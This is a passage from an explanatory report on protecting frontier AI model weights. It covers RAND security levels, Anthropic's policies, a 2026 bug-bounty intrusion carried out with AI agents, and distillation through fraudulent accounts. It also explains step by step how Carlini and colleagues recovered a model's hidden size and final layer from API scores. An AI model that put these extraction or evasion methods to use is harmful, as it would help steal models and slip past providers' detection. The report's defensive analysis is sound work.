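| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, hardware keys for sensitive access | Not specified |
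| SL3 | Crime syndicates, corporate spies, insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying harder | 2 |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | Confidential computing, output limits built into hardware | 4 |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Weights on a completely isolated network, except when serving customers | 8 |

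The levels are informed judgements based largely on interviews with about 30 experts. The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, left open whether a company could keep serving customers at that level. Thiergart co-leads a task force of about 40 people trying to make SL5 possible. A first revision of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared in 2026, but it only describes what a company would have to build.

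### Where do the developers stand?

Developers rarely publish their own RAND security level. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, that a few might have begun on SL4, and that some were much further behind. This was a personal impression and is now 18 months old. METR compared twelve developers' safety policies in December 2025. All except Naver's include measures to secure the weights, but a policy doesn't show how well those measures work.

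Anthropic has published more than most about its own security. In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter standard called ASL-3, with more than 100 security controls aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state. ASL-3 resembles RAND's SL3, but that same month Anthropic changed a footnote in its policy to exclude sophisticated insiders, and insiders whom a state has compromised, from the attackers the standard covers. RAND includes insiders in SL3 and considers them one of the biggest risks for a company that has reached only SL2.

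Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new version keeps the ASL-3 protections, requires security against insider threats and names SL4 in its recommendations for the industry.

A company can recommend a security level to the whole industry without promising to reach it itself. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic now commits to some measures, including a RAND security level, only if other companies match them. Anthropic argues that it might otherwise fall behind, which it thinks would be bad for safety. Mowshowitz objects that a company should try very hard to do at least what it says everyone should be required to do. The 8 July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has a separate section for industry recommendations.

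Anthropic's ASL-3 standard therefore covers theft by capable criminals but not by a state that makes stealing Claude a priority. That gap is uncomfortable because Anthropic's models are good at hacking, and an intelligence service would most want models with that skill.

### How fast can a thief copy a terabyte?

The weights of a frontier model can take up terabytes of storage, so a provider can slow a theft by limiting how fast data leaves the computers that hold them. Copying one terabyte takes about 2.8 hours at 100 megabytes a second and about 11.6 days at one megabyte a second.

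The extra time helps only if someone notices the transfer. METR's stolen API key went unnoticed for three weeks. A thief limited to one megabyte a second could copy about 1.8 terabytes in that time.

In May 2025, Anthropic described its own bandwidth limits as preliminary. Its security systems can block suspicious traffic when they detect unusual bandwidth use. Over time, Anthropic expects to lower the limits until even an intruder who has broken into much of its network would find it very difficult to get the model weights out before being detected.

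The right limit on outgoing data is hard to choose because the site also has to send answers to customers. Suppose it sends text to 100,000 customers at once, at 100 tokens a second each and four bytes a token. That is 40 megabytes a second, enough to send a terabyte in about seven hours. A single limit that allowed this traffic would be too high to protect the weights. The provider would need a separate, tightly controlled route for customers' text and a much lower limit everywhere else.

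RAND's experts argued heatedly about limits on output. Some thought they were extremely useful and put little burden on legitimate users, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm normal work. At SL4, RAND no longer trusts software at critical points, so it recommends enforcing the limit in hardware. Otherwise, an intruder who controlled the software could raise the limit.

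### The October 2026 intrusion

In October 2026, the start-up Cathedral got into some of Anthropic's business systems while taking part in the company's bug bounty programme. Its researchers had tried for several days to break in and failed. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Cathedral then used AI agents, which found a way in through third-party business software in less than 12 hours. They reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and internal messages. Some of the messages discussed advanced AI models, according to UA.News' *Cathedral startup gained access to Anthropic data in under 12 hours*.

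Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems, which held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. It said Cathedral had not reached source code or weights. It also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company had cut off access the same day.

The two companies disagree about how serious the intrusion was and whether Cathedral behaved properly. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, citing the *Washington Post*, Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security consequences and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral's report says that it kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice. Both have a commercial interest in their version, since Cathedral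 sells cybersecurity services to US government agencies and Anthropic was preparing to go public.

Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings and called them serious. He thought Anthropic could have done better with its outside software suppliers.

The result is consistent with good separation between Anthropic's business systems and its models. But the published accounts don't describe any attempt to reach the weights, so the intrusion didn't really test the controls around them.

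The internal messages could also be valuable to a rival. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that know-how about building models, unlike weights, is scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Someone can pass on part of it in a short conversation, so a limit on outbound data offers little protection.

People can take this kind of information without breaking into a computer. Thiergart mentions a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents about chip design. 24 Chasa's *Стартъп на бивши служители на Мъск проби защитата на Anthropic* reports an arrest in October over alleged eavesdropping on an OpenAI conference room.

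### What a model's outputs reveal

Ordinary API responses can also reveal exact details of a model's design. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the final layer of two commercial models and the size of that layer in three others.

To choose the next token, a language model first turns the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden vector, *h*. It then multiplies *h* by its final layer, a large table of weights *W*, to produce a list of scores, *z* = *Wh*, with one score for every token in its vocabulary. This list is much longer than the hidden vector. In one version of the open model LLaMA, for example, the list has 32,000 scores and the hidden vector has 4,096 numbers.

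This difference in length restricts which scores the model can produce. An invented model might have five tokens and two numbers in its hidden vector. Every list of five scores it produces is then a weighted sum of the same two columns of *W*. Anyone who has two lists that aren't multiples of each other can combine them to make every later list, however many prompts they send. They can infer from this that the hidden vector has two numbers.

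The same count works for a real model. Carlini and colleagues sent random prompts to the open model Pythia 1.4B and counted the independent lists of scores. The count rose with each new prompt and stopped at about 2,048, the true length of the hidden vector. Because computers round numbers, the researchers had to look for a sharp drop in the strength of successive patterns instead of an exact cut-off.

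From these lists, the researchers can also recover the final layer, *W*, but only as *WG*, where *G* is an unknown square matrix that mixes the columns of *W*. The APIs didn't return complete lists of scores, but the researchers could reconstruct them from two features meant for developers. One showed the scores of the most likely tokens, and the other let customers make chosen tokens more or less likely.

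| OpenAI model | Length of hidden vector | Cost of finding the length | Cost of recovering the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12, estimated |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000, estimated |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000, estimated |

OpenAI approved the tests in advance and confirmed the lengths. The researchers deleted the data afterwards and chose not to extract the final layer of the three models with estimated costs.

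The final layer is a small part of a large model. In the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, it has about 131 million weights (32,000 × 4,096), just under 2% of the total. In the 65-billion-parameter version, the share is about 0.4%. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to learn the weights of the other layers, whose calculations are more complicated than one multiplication. They also saw no immediate practical consequence of learning the final layer.

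OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to block the method or make it more expensive. The researchers suggested refusing any request that uses both developer features at once, since having both makes the attack about ten times cheaper. A provider can also add random noise to the scores, though this makes them less useful.

Customer checks would have made no difference here, because a verified company with hardware keys would have received the same scores as anyone else. The smallest extraction cost $4. The result is good evidence that a minor API feature can expose some weights, but it doesn't show that anyone could extract a whole frontier model this way. RAND's experts agreed that the feasibility of AI-specific attacks was very uncertain, and RAND called for more research.

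### Distillation through fraudulent accounts

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, copies what a model can do without recovering its weights. The new model can differ in size and design. Developers often distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude in violation of the company's terms. It reported more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

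| Developer | Exchanges | Abilities targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive replies |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by AI agents, tool use |

Anthropic said it had identified each developer with high confidence from network addresses, request metadata and other technical signs. In some cases, other companies had seen the same behaviour on their platforms. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reported the accusations the same day. The Romanian newspaper Libertatea later reported that Anthropic had accused Alibaba of similar conduct.

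The number of exchanges is probably reliable, because Anthropic can count its own traffic. Outsiders have less reason to be sure who was behind that traffic, because Anthropic didn't publish the underlying records and its announcement includes no reply from the accused companies. Anthropic competes with these companies and used the case to argue for export controls on chips. Anthropic also said that the companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on abilities extracted from American models, but it gave no measurement of how much Claude's answers had improved their models.

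### Why limits on single accounts fall short

Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts is about 670 per account. Anthropic didn't say how long the campaigns lasted, but if they lasted three months, each account averaged about seven exchanges a day. An office worker could send that many, and a company's program could send more in a minute. To cut the total by 90%, Anthropic would have needed to limit every account to about 67 exchanges over the whole period, which would have made Claude useless to most customers.

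Some accounts were much busier than this average. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges, so they averaged at least 3,400 each. That would be a lot for one person but not for a business.

RAND's SL3 measures include a limit on requests from the same credentials. This can slow someone copying a model through one account, but it does little against someone who can keep opening more. According to Anthropic, one reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

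Limits on outbound data don't help either. At 10 kilobytes each, all 16 million answers would total 160 gigabytes, less than a fifth of the terabyte in the earlier example. The answers would also leave as normal replies to customers, which the provider has to allow.

### Which defences might work?

Identity checks would make it much harder to open 24,000 accounts. OpenAI lets each person verify only one account or organisation, so someone trying to copy a model through that many accounts would need 24,000 people with valid IDs. Anthropic has strengthened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters used most often.

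But a copier needs far fewer accounts if they belong to real businesses, which have higher limits. If 100 companies split 16 million exchanges evenly, each would make 160,000, or about 1,800 a day for three months, which is unremarkable for business software. The checks would still help after Anthropic discovered the copying, because a banned company can't come back as easily as someone using a false name.

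Country rules have a similar weakness. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, yet it says three Chinese developers obtained millions of answers. The rule gives Anthropic a clear reason to close an account once it knows who is using it, but resellers hide their customers' identities.

Providers can also hide a model's reasoning, the text it writes while working through a problem before answering. A rival can learn more from the worked steps than from the answer alone. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek and Moonshot both tried to obtain Claude's reasoning, which suggests that it is valuable. But when a provider hides the reasoning, honest customers can't check how the model reached its conclusion. Hiding it also gives less protection when the answer alone is useful for training. MiniMax mainly wanted coding and tool use, and a working program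 can do a lot to help train another model even without an explanation.

Pattern detection is better suited to these campaigns because it can compare accounts that look harmless on their own. Anthropic looks for very similar prompts sent tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts and focused on a few valuable abilities. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated bursts.

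Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Detection can work, but Anthropic didn't say how many of the 13 million exchanges had already taken place when it noticed the campaign, and it didn't publish a false-alarm rate.

False alarms are a concern because an insurer that runs the same prompt on 50,000 claims also sends repetitive requests about one narrow subject. The main difference is that the insurer uses its own account, while a distillation campaign uses hundreds of supposedly unrelated accounts. A provider can compare payment details, timing and network addresses without reading any prompts, so it could do this even for customers who store their own data, though comparing their prompts would be much harder.

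Anthropic also shares technical signs of distillation with other AI developers, cloud companies and authorities, which should help when someone copying a model uses several providers. It is trying to make Claude's outputs less useful for unauthorised training without making them worse for customers. That may be difficult, since clear and correct answers are useful to both customers and copiers.

### Is distillation theft?

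Anthropic calls the campaigns attacks and the copying illicit. RAND's study covers mimicry as well as theft, so it lists distillation among the ways to attack a model's weights. People who regard distillation as theft can point out that the copiers used false accounts and broke the terms, and that a rival gets cheaply what another company spent heavily to develop.

On the other side, someone who copies a model through distillation takes no file from Anthropic, and Anthropic still has its model. Distillation is also a normal training method. AI developers trained their own models on vast amounts of other people's writing, often without asking, so their complaints about rivals learning from their models' outputs can seem selective.

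The answer affects who should respond. A provider can close accounts and sue for breach of contract without government help. Anthropic wants governments involved too, and argues that distillation undermines export controls by giving foreign developers another way to catch up.

"Theft" seems too strong a word for the training itself, but "fraud" fairly describes opening thousands of accounts under false pretences. A company that registered honestly and then trained a rival model on Claude's answers would have broken Anthropic's terms but not committed that fraud.

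The danger to the public is the same in either case. Anthropic says that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is plausible, because someone who collects Claude's answers about coding doesn't collect its refusals. The copier could add its own safeguards, though, and Anthropic's announcement includes no tests of the three developers' models. If a copier publishes the weights of a distilled model that is good at hacking, no provider can vet its users or switch it off.
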